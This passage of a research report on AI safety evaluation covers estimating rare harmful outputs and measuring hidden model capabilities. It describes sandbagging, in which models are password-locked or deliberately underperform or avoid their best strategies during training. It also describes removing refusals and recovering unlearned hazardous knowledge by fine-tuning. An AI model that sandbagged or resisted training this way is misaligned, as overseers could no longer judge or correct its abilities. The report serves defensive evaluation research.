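using natural logarithms. A higher probability gives a higher score, and the score can take any value, so extending a line of scores never produces a probability above 100%. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line once ψ is high enough:

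log(share above ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. If only one query in n scores above ψ, the share is 1/n and its logarithm is −log n. Solving −log n = aψ + b gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a.

(The paper's printed formula has the opposite sign before b, which doesn't follow from the line above it.) Converting back gives a forecast probability of e^(−e^(−ψ(n))). Jones and colleagues find a and b by fitting the straight line to the ten highest scores in the test.

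Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Their scores are −2.63 and −2.22, so ten times as many queries raised the score by about 0.41. If every further tenfold increase adds the same amount, the score will be −1.81 at 10,000 queries and −1.41 at 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. A developer who had seen nothing worse than 1 in 10,000 would therefore expect a much more effective query to appear after release.

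### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. A model without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models from 2024 and the corresponding base models. For comparison, they used a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

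The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Top-ten line | Log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error of 1.7 is large, a factor of about 50, but 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. That share was 86% when Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% and the average of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by an average factor of at least 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even errors of that size rarely amounted to more than a few percentage points.

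The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The line fitted to the top ten queries underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal model. The log-normal model fits a bell curve that depends mostly on ordinary queries, which are a poor guide to the worst ones.

For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence from the model's token probabilities, without generating any answers. This misses every other way to give the same information. In a more realistic test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they generated 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing a telltale word. The average error fell to 0.17, but there was also much less room for large errors, because the smallest nonzero rate observable in 500 answers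 is 0.2%. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking, self-preserving or self-copying options in multiple-choice questions across 100,000 system prompts. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal model. Choosing such an option shows a propensity but doesn't show that the model could carry out the action.

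All of these forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, but real attackers adapt, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. The method also requires the highest test scores to indicate how high later scores will be. A password-locked model might have a negligible elicitation probability on every query without the password and 100% on any query with it. If no test query contained the password, a line fitted to the ten highest scores would not predict that jump.

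### Sampling from a substitute model

Importance sampling makes a rare event common and then corrects for having done so. A tester builds a substitute model that shows the behaviour more often than the original, samples answers from it, and gives each answer a weight:

weight = (probability of the answer under the original) / (probability of the answer under the substitute).

The estimate is the sum of the weights of the answers that show the behaviour, divided by the total number of answers. It is unbiased as long as the substitute can produce every relevant answer that the original can.

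Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. In 100,000 attempts, it gives a harmful list eight times and a harmful story twice, on average. A substitute model gives the list 40% of the time and the story 10% of the time. Each harmful answer from the substitute is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the substitute, which is 0.0002 for both the list and the story. About 250 of 500 answers from the substitute will be harmful, so the estimated rate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 1 in 10,000, which is correct. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would contain no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

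Wu and Hilton (2024) applied the idea to inputs instead of answers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Their models always chose the most probable next token, so all the randomness came from the input. They drew strings of tokens from eight simple distributions, such as random English words, and estimated how often a model would output one particular token. The true probabilities, which they measured with more than 4 billion random inputs, were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

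"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the rare output, with methods that extrapolate from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. One extrapolation method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each recorded activation into two parts and recombines the parts in every possible pairing. This turns 65,536 activations into over 4 billion artificial ones, but it assumes the two parts are independent. Importance sampling did better overall, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. The weakness of importance sampling is that finding inputs that trigger the output can be as hard as finding a jailbreak.

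In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate how likely a model is to answer a given query harmfully. They first showed why one answer per query isn't enough. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models with safety training, and had another model judge the answers. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

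| Model | One answer at temperature zero | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. If the judge mislabelled one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, 63% of requests would appear to produce a harmful answer even if none did. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

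They built the substitute with activation steering. They took the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless examples and added it to the model's activations as it wrote, which made harmful answers more likely. They also considered mixing the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, or using the steered model for the first part of an answer and the original for the rest. Switching back early helps because tokens from the original don't change the weight. They used a tenth of the requests to search for the settings that should give the most stable estimates.

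With this method, Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. Ordinary sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many answers. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for made-up facts. It requires access to the model's weights, so most outside testers could not use it on a closed model.

### From one query to a population

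An estimate for one query is a poor guide to the risk from the same request worded differently. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million, but it was 19% for the paraphrase most likely to get one. An ordinary user could have written any of the paraphrases, since none was an attempt at a jailbreak.

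To predict risk over many queries, Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of the behaviour for each query in a test set, then calculated the share F of queries with a probability at or below a given level. The chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds that level is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if 99.8% of test queries are at or below the level, the chance is about 86% for 1,000 new queries.

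They tried this by using 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to predict the rest, and the predictions were close. But the split was random, so most requests probably had paraphrases in both sets, and entirely new requests would be harder to predict. With raw test results, the formula gives zero for any level that no test query exceeded, so forecasting worse queries still requires extrapolation. Importance sampling can improve the kind of extrapolation Jones and colleagues used by replacing their single harmful sentence with an estimate covering every harmful answer the judge recognises.

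### When the substitute misses a route

A substitute can produce many harmful answers and still give a bad estimate. Suppose the substitute in the earlier example gave the story 50% of the time but the list only once in 100,000 answers. A story's weight would be 0.00004 and a list's would be 8. In 99.5% of tests with 500 answers, no list would appear, and the estimate would be about 1 in 50,000, which is five times too low. In the other 0.5%, a single list would raise the estimate to 1.6%, which is 160 times too high. The estimates would average out to the true rate over many tests, but almost every individual estimate would be too low.

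This error is hard to notice from the results. The tester would have about 250 harmful answers, all with the same weight, and repeating the test would usually give the same number.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to prevent the problem while building the substitute. They start with a copy of the original model and train it in small steps, with fresh samples at each step. The training combines three things:

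1. A surrogate score rewards the model for moving towards the event before the event has ever occurred. If the event is that a certain word appears in the text, the surrogate is the average log-probability of that word at each position.
2. A penalty discourages the model from changing its token probabilities too far from the original's. This limits how much it can concentrate on one easy route.
3. A feedback rule adjusts the penalty. If a few samples carry most of the weight, the program strengthens the penalty, and if the weights are more even than its target, it relaxes it.

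Unlike steering, this training doesn't need examples of the event, but it does need a good surrogate. If the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the surrogate could reward any delete command. This is too broad, because many attempts would lack the permissions, but the only harm is wasted samples. A surrogate that rewarded just one way of deleting data could make the substitute avoid the others. The feedback rule wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because it is based only on the routes that appear in the samples. In the list-and-story example, the 250 equal weights would look ideal.

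Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events in texts by GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most of the events were the appearance of a chosen word, because its probability can be calculated accurately even when it is 1 in a billion. For ten events in 50-token texts, with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability. Ordinary sampling would need about 92 million. Even including the training of the substitute, the method used about 950 times less computation.

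The method's advantage over ordinary sampling shrinks when an event is more common or can happen in more ways. The appearance of three common words in any order had a probability of 0.7%, and estimating it took about 146 times as much work as ordinary sampling. When the three words had to appear in a fixed order, the rarest event took 1,152 samples. The rarest any-order event took 4,096, even though it was about three times as common, because the substitute has to cover more ways of producing it.

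In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) avoid training a substitute. Like Karan and Du's sampling method, their program repeatedly rewrites a text from a random point onwards, but it favours unusual texts instead of probable ones. They vary the strength of this preference to get samples ranging from ordinary to extreme, which the program reweights and combines. They used it to study how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read.

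Yang and colleagues compared this procedure with their own on the chosen-word events. This procedure was accurate for moderately rare events but never produced one with a probability below about 1 in 100,000, even with 38% more computing. Changing one text a little at a time may not reach a rare event if none of the intermediate texts look promising.

### Splitting a rare event into stages

Splitting estimates the probability of a rare event by dividing the path to it into intermediate stages. The tester chooses a score that rises as a sample gets closer to the event, and sets a series of score levels, the last of which is the event itself. The probability of the event is the probability of reaching the first level, multiplied by the probability of reaching the second from the first, and so on. If there are six levels and a tenth of the samples at each stage reach the next level, the estimated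 probability of the event is 1 in a million.

A program might start with 1,000 random samples and keep the 100 with the highest scores. It copies these until there are 1,000 again, then changes each copy at random without letting its score fall below the lowest score among the 100 it kept. It repeats this until the samples reach the event, then multiplies the shares of samples that passed each round to estimate the event's probability. Errors in the shares also multiply, so if each of six shares is 20% too low, the final estimate is only about a quarter of the true value.

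*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to the problem that Wu and Hilton studied, with the same small models and input distributions. The paper's program changes activations rather than text because it can't change words gradually. The splitting score is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. When it reaches zero, the model would output the target.

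This avoids the search for a triggering input. For the rarest tokens, that search often found nothing and so gave an estimate of zero. However, the program must assume a distribution for the activations, and Parulekar and Liu trace some of its worst underestimates to that assumption. The program may also reach activations that no actual text would produce. Their estimates varied more from token to token than those from QLD, but were generally closer to the truth. The QLD estimates tended to be too high.

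### How to score an estimate

Whether splitting or QLD did better depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Squared error is a poor measure for probabilities this small, because an estimate of 1 in a million for a true rate of 1 in a billion is a thousand times too high but off by only about a millionth. Relative squared error penalises an estimate of zero by 1 and an estimate ten times the true rate by 81, so a method that never detects anything can look good.

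Wu and Hilton scored estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, r − log r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. The loss depends only on this ratio and penalises underestimates more heavily, but it is infinite when the estimate is zero, so they adjusted every method's estimates with a fitted curve. Fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have when testing a new model.

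Parulekar and Liu propose a more general rule with an adjustable parameter, α. At α = 1.5, it penalises an estimate that is ten times too low as much as one that is ten times too high. At higher values, underestimates cost more. A small added constant keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. Without that constant, and after scaling for the size of the true probability, the penalties are:

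| Error in the estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 (Itakura–Saito) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too low | 2.96 | 6.70 |
| 10 times too high | 2.96 | 1.40 |
| 100 times too low | 16.2 | 94.4 |
| 100 times too high | 16.2 | 3.6 |

At α = 1.5, splitting beat QLD on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. At α = 2, QLD won because it tends to overestimate and so avoided the heaviest penalties. A tester deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably prefer QLD for that reason. But a method that always gives high estimates would also do fairly well under this scoring rule, and too many false alarms could lead a developer to ignore the results.

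Yang and colleagues use a simpler measure, the error in powers of ten that 95% of estimates stay within. This measure shows how reliable a single test is, which an average can hide. They count an estimate of zero as an infinite error. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of their method's estimates were within about 1.2 powers of ten of the true probability, for events with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 million.

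The reference values treated as true can themselves be uncertain. In Wu and Hilton's benchmark, an event with a probability of 1 in a billion would occur only about four times in the 4 billion reference samples. Parulekar and Liu put the standard error of such a reference value at about 48%.

### Difficult tasks and agent runs

None of these studies measures how often a model succeeds at a difficult task.

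| Study | Source of randomness | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Queries and answers | Harmful instructions, misaligned choices |
| Angell and colleagues | Answers to one query, then paraphrases | Harmful answers, sycophancy, made-up facts |
| Wu and Hilton | Inputs | One chosen token |
| Parulekar and Liu | Inputs | One chosen token |
| Yang and colleagues | Answers to one prompt | Chosen words, profanity |
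| Dorman and colleagues | Answers to one prompt | Hard-to-read or improbable text |

The studies of harmful outputs mostly involve models that can give the answer but usually refuse. Steering works on these models because it makes refusal less likely, but it wouldn't give a model the skill to write an exploit that it usually gets wrong. A tester could use a stronger model as the substitute, but that model might write solutions that the original hardly ever would and miss the clumsier ones that the original sometimes writes. The weights would then have the same problem as in the list-and-story example.

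Extrapolation may fail for a similar reason. Among thousands of ways to word a forbidden request, some will get past a refusal, and the chance of finding a very good one grows with the number of attempts. But if a model can't do one step of a task, rewording the request may not help unless the new wording supplies that step. A line fitted to the ten highest scores would then predict success rates that the model never reaches. Testers would have to check the forecasts on hard tasks separately, and they can't confirm that an exploit works just by searching for a particular word.

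Importance sampling is also harder to use on agents because their outputs are long. The weight of an answer is the product of one ratio per token. If the substitute makes each token of some answer 5% less likely than the original does, the weight is 13 after 50 tokens and has more than 220 digits after 10,000. Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to conversations by simulating the user. The user's replies wouldn't affect the weights, because the same simulator would respond to both models, but every message from the model would affect them. Yang and colleagues give autonomous agents as a reason for their work, though their longest texts were 50 tokens.

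Splitting may suit agents better, since many of their tasks have natural stages. In AISI's 32-step network attack, a tester could save the state of every run that reached step 16, restart many runs from those points, and do the same at step 24. If a tenth of the original runs reached step 16, a tenth of the restarts from there reached step 24, and a tenth of the restarts from step 24 finished, the overall success rate would be 1 in 1,000. The tester could estimate that rate from 300 partial runs, whereas 300 complete runs would probably include no successes. The restarts would have to begin from many different saved runs, because an agent that reached step 16 may have done something earlier that makes the later steps much easier or impossible.

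## How far elicitation recovers what a model can do

The estimates in the previous section apply only to the conditions testers used. Elicitation is the search for conditions under which the model performs better. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance testers measured and the best performance anyone could have obtained.

Nobody knows the best performance obtainable from an ordinary model, so researchers can't measure how far elicitation falls short of it. Instead, they build models whose hidden abilities they know and check how much of those abilities each elicitation method recovers.

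### What a success or a failure proves

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt would make it give good answers across a representative set of inputs. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, it can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but can't include a French–English dictionary.

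As with Harding and Sharadin's protocol, good results with one such prompt prove the capability, but failures with many don't disprove it, because no one can try every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible strings of just 20 tokens. For this reason, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that testing with prompts can give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour.

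If an elicitation method has recovered hidden abilities from many models that had them, its failure on a new model is some evidence that that model has no hidden abilities to recover.

### Four methods, by the access they need

Anyone who can use a model can try better prompts and tools. Besides the techniques described at the start of the report, the AI Security Institute suggests having several copies of a model criticise one another's work. Its checklist includes establishing a baseline, running a pilot study and reporting what didn't help as well as what did. The institute says that elicitation is partly a craft, and that methods which work on one model or task often transfer poorly to others.

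A developer can also make a version of a model that doesn't refuse requests, often called a helpful-only model. This removes the most obvious reason for a low score on a dangerous task, but it requires the developer's cooperation or access to the weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, made such a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its performance on general benchmarks.

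Fine-tuning on demonstrations recovers more of what a model can do because it trains the model on correct solutions to the task. The tester needs access to the weights or a fine-tuning service, and someone has to write the solutions or get them from another model.

Reinforcement learning on the task needs similar access and usually more computing, but it doesn't need example solutions. It works only if the tester can recognise a good answer and the model occasionally produces one.

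### Tests on password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues tested the last two methods on models they had locked with a password. These models performed well when given the password and imitated a much weaker model without it. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password, mostly in models with about 7 billion parameters. The tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining faults in code, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

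On the three tasks with long answers, one correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a multiple-choice answer contains less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. On the fault-finding task, the model remained well below its performance with the password, even with many demonstrations.

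The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the quantity. Locked models given demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but often stayed far below their real ability, however many demonstrations they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

Training on demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also unlocked the rest, and this mostly worked even when different branches had different passwords. But training on a subject in which the model had never underperformed was not very effective at unlocking the others.

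One reinforcement learning procedure collected 640 attempts per round and trained the model on the best 64, for 50 rounds. It recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and fault-finding, as long as the locked model's initial performance wasn't too low. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model that was very bad at the subject. When successes are rare, there is little to reinforce. If 0.1% of attempts succeed, about half the rounds contain no success, and in those rounds the model trains only on failed attempts.

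These results may make elicitation look easier than it is. The researchers had trained most of the models to be good at the task before locking them, so the ability may have been unusually easy to recover. The lock was also a simple rule that later training could remove. In a small experiment, models that had learned the lock from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that had learned it afterwards.

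*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compares elicitation techniques on models with hidden capabilities. Taylor and colleagues cite it as further evidence that fine-tuning on a few samples brings out locked capabilities, and as a case where training a model not to refuse also worked.

### The auditing game

The researchers in these tests knew which models were hiding something, but the evaluators in a game that Taylor and colleagues published in December 2025 had to find out. One team at the AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The evaluators had 160 person-hours to identify the two without training any of the models, then another 80 in which they could train them. A judgment counted as correct only if it put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for an underperforming model, or at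 50% or less for an honest one.

| Model | Type | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforming | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforming | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The evaluators were right about one of the five models without training and two with it. Before training, they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Taylor and colleagues suspect that the evaluators exaggerated some of their estimates to meet the rules for winning, so the table shows their verdicts more reliably than their confidence.

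Prompting caused most of the early mistakes. The evaluators gave each model worked examples and 16 different system prompts, expecting an underperforming model to improve most. But honest models also improved, sometimes with prompts unrelated to the task, such as Bible verses. One model, Cedar, gained less from prompting than another, Yew. The evaluators never found a principled way to tell a suspicious improvement from an innocent one.

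Training worked much better. For each test, the evaluators took one transcript of a stronger model, a version of Claude Opus, solving a problem that the tested model had found hard. They trained the tested model on this transcript repeatedly and kept the version that scored highest. On every test they tried, this raised Cedar's score above the one it reached with its password. They ran out of time to try it on Oak in the hacking challenges, the only test on which Oak underperformed. When Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points, compared with 13 when they supplied the password.

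A single correct demonstration fully restored the performance of both underperforming models, but it had to come from the right test. A demonstration of a science question raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points, because Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task. Oak underperformed on only one kind, and demonstrations from other tests hardly helped it. Training the models not to refuse helped neither, and most scores fell. Taylor and colleagues note that researchers who had succeeded with this kind of training often used examples much closer to the test.

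The same training also raised some honest models' scores. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, so the evaluators remained suspicious of it. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using this kind of training to remove underperformance rather than to detect it. This suits a developer choosing safeguards, who needs a score close to the model's real ability whether or not the model was sandbagging, but investigators still have no reliable way to tell whether a model is sandbagging.

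The game involved one team of evaluators, and both underperforming models were made from the same original model. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model that sandbags for its own reasons might be harder to restore than a password-locked one.

### Undoing attempts to remove knowledge

A developer may also claim that a model has lost a capability because they trained it to forget. Che and colleagues tested such claims on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, made using eight training methods meant to remove hazardous biological knowledge. They tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks on the model's input and six tampering attacks, which alter its weights or internal activations. The table gives scores on a multiple-choice biology test where guessing would score 25%.

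| Method of removal | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Without attacks, all four treated models seemed to have almost no knowledge of the subject. The best input attack on the model with representation rerouting raised its score by only two points, so a tester who relied on prompts would probably have believed that the knowledge was gone. Tampering brought the score back to 66%. The one method that resisted tampering left a model that often had trouble producing fluent text.

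Fine-tuning was the most effective kind of tampering. It took no more than 16 training steps and 128 examples, and with six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two forms of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input attack. When Che and colleagues repeated the comparison with a private attack from the AI Security Institute, fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 models.

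This makes fine-tuning useful even for a model that the public can only prompt. A developer can fine-tune a private copy and treat the result as a cautious estimate of what somebody might later achieve with a clever prompt. Che and colleagues present this as an empirical pattern, not a guarantee. The original model was an exception, as an input attack raised its score to 75% and tampering raised it only to 71%. All the models they tested came from that one fairly small original.

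An attack that removes a model's refusals may also damage its abilities, in which case the resulting model isn't very dangerous. *TamperBench* (2026) is a toolkit that measures both refusals and abilities after each attack, so testers can see whether a compliant model is still competent.

### Revealing a capability or teaching one

When a score rises after fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model has the capability, but the original may not have had it. A large improvement can also be misleading. In the auditing game's tic-tac-toe test, most of the models scored close to 100% after training on one demonstration. The computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen, without getting better at tic-tac-toe.

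Oak's improvement is harder to interpret. The password revealed at least 13 points of hidden ability. The other 22 points may have been learned from the demonstration, or may be existing ability that the password didn't elicit. Chance probably contributed too, because the procedure kept whichever version scored best on the test.

When a model's weights are published, whether a capability is latent or absent affects only the resources an attacker needs, because anyone can train the model either way. The distinction matters more for a closed model, whose users can't train it but might find a prompt that brings out a latent capability. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, write that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability, while teaching a new one requires more information. They also explain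 that scores alone can't separate the two cases, because a latent capability and an absent one can give the same score before training and both can improve with more data.

One test is to ask how many examples the model needs. Donoway and colleagues turn this into a measure in bits. Before the model trains on each example, the tester records how surprising it found the correct answer, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave that answer. The excess description length is the total surprise over n examples, minus n times the average surprise of the finished model on new examples:

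EDL = Σ (surprise at example i before training on it) − n × (final average surprise).

It measures how much the model absorbed from the examples that also helps with new ones.

Suppose two models each train on 100 four-option questions. Both start by guessing, with a surprise of 2 bits per question, and end up giving the right answer a probability of 90%, a surprise of 0.15 bits. One reaches that level after a single example, so its total excess surprise above that level is about 1.8 bits. The other improves steadily over all 100, and its excess is about 92 bits. Training probably only taught the first model to use knowledge it already had, but it seems to have taught the second model the subject itself.

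*Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that when training brings out a capability a language model already has, a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large share of the model's maximum performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap left by pretraining. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can store 400 bytes, about as much as a few sentences of text. That is far too little to hold a body of knowledge, so most of what the model can do after this training must have been there before.

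A small number of bits in the examples doesn't prove that the model already had the capability. In tic-tac-toe a player makes at most five moves, so demonstrating a winning game conveys only a few bits, yet it clearly teaches those moves. Donoway and colleagues show that one example can resolve many bits of uncertainty about a rule. They also warn that a model may improve quickly at first just by learning the expected format. These tests are most convincing when the task requires much more knowledge than the examples contain.

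Another test is to give the same training to a model known to lack the skill. If the suspect model gains 30 points and the comparison model gains 5, hidden ability is a plausible explanation for the extra 25. Choosing the comparison model is hard, however. In the auditing game, the evaluators used a small model they knew was honest, but it gained 10 points on one set of reasoning tasks, and other honest models responded to different prompts. It can also be hard to establish that a model lacks a skill. Taylor and colleagues had to limit how far the honest models' scores could fall during preparation because they had no reliable way to verify that a model had lost an ability.

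A tester can also train the model on unrelated material. Che and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text, which is unlikely to teach much specialised knowledge about dangerous biology. If a model's score on that subject jumps after such training, the model must have kept most of the knowledge. Che and colleagues found that models which recovered more also tended to be more vulnerable to attacks on their input.

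### A worst-case test before a release

OpenAI faced this problem in practice in 2025, when it was deciding whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, strong training software and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

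For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss using reinforcement learning with a web browser and a mixture of public and specialist data. It also had another model, o3, insert errors into laboratory protocols for gpt-oss to find. Scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing. On one set of long-answer questions, the released version scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version did better than human experts. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, despite the extra training. It scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, and about the same as o3 on average on tests by an outside organisation, SecureBio.

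In cybersecurity, training on 264 hacking challenges produced only a slight improvement, well within the margin of error. On a harder test with simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues explain these results convincingly. The original model had never refused the tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing rarely helped. Most failures came from poor time management, clumsy tool use and giving up too soon, and earlier training had already worked on such general skills.

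Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning and several ways of choosing among attempts, none of which added more than four percentage points. Extrapolating from their results, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. They consider this feasible for a well-funded attacker searching open-source code on private machines, but think it would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

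OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" level in either field. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

The negative result is stronger evidence than a failure with prompts alone, because the testers had better training methods than most attackers. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training data were limited, their agents had only basic tools, and more pretraining might restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with rival open models that had not been fine-tuned in the same way. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them, so the comparison errs toward overstating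 the risk added by its release. It does not show how dangerous any of these models could become with future methods.

### When elicitation puts a limit on risk

In the essay *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Clymer asks when a developer can treat an elicited score as an upper limit on how dangerous a model will be in use. His answer depends on whether the danger comes from people or from the model's own behaviour.

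If the limit comes from people, testers stand in for the attacker, which Clymer calls human-bounding elicitation. The limit holds if the testers are at least as capable as the attackers they represent, so the developer mainly has to compare the two groups' skill and labour. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch any lone terrorist. They don't outmatch everyone who works on open models, but they can read the same published research that a lone attacker would use. The developer has to repeat the test as elicitation methods improve, but if the weights are already public, a bad result comes too late to withhold them.

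The model itself may also do better in deployment than in testing, for example because it underperformed when it recognised a test. The developer then has to build a version that represents the worst the model might do, which Clymer calls generalisation-bounding elicitation. A developer who relies on prompting a helpful-only model has to list the reasons it might underperform and show that helpful-only training would remove most of them. That training would probably expose and remove a general reluctance to do harm, but it might miss sandbagging on a few important tasks, so the developer also needs evidence that the model doesn't do this.

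Fine-tuning on the dangerous task needs less trust in the model, but Clymer's argument for it still depends on three claims:

- If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it would also do so on the training tasks.
- Underperforming during training leads to a worse score.
- Training then removes the underperformance, including on the test tasks.

The first claim is doubtful when examples are scarce. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. A model that underperforms on only one of the test tasks will never have done so during training, so training has nothing to correct. This is close to what happened when Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on demonstrations from other tests. Even with plenty of tasks, training penalizes a model very little for underperforming very rarely, and Clymer warns that the behavior may persist. This could be serious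 if the release decision depends on whether the model can do even one of the tasks.

The second claim fails when the model is better than its demonstrators. Training then rewards it for copying inferior work, as it did when Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations from Llama-7B. This can happen even if the model isn't better than people overall, because its best strategy may differ from theirs. Clymer notes that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent trained to imitate the experts might do worse than one left to work in its own way.

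Reinforcement learning doesn't rely on imitation, but someone still has to recognise the better answers, and the model has to try them. A model could deliberately avoid its best strategies during training, leaving nothing good to reinforce. Clymer thinks people could often counter this by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it carries it out competently. This works only for strategies people can think of.

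Experiments on password-locked models support the third claim best, although Clymer notes that researchers designed all of those models to underperform. A developer could allow for some remaining error with a safety margin. But the experiments can't show how large the margin should be for an ability nobody has brought out, because researchers can only measure the recovery of abilities they have already seen.

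## Whether a model's internals reveal what it never displays

An ability that nobody has seen in a model's answers might still leave traces in the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Researchers can read the activations to look for these traces. They can also alter the activations or the weights and see whether the model does better.

### What a probe reads

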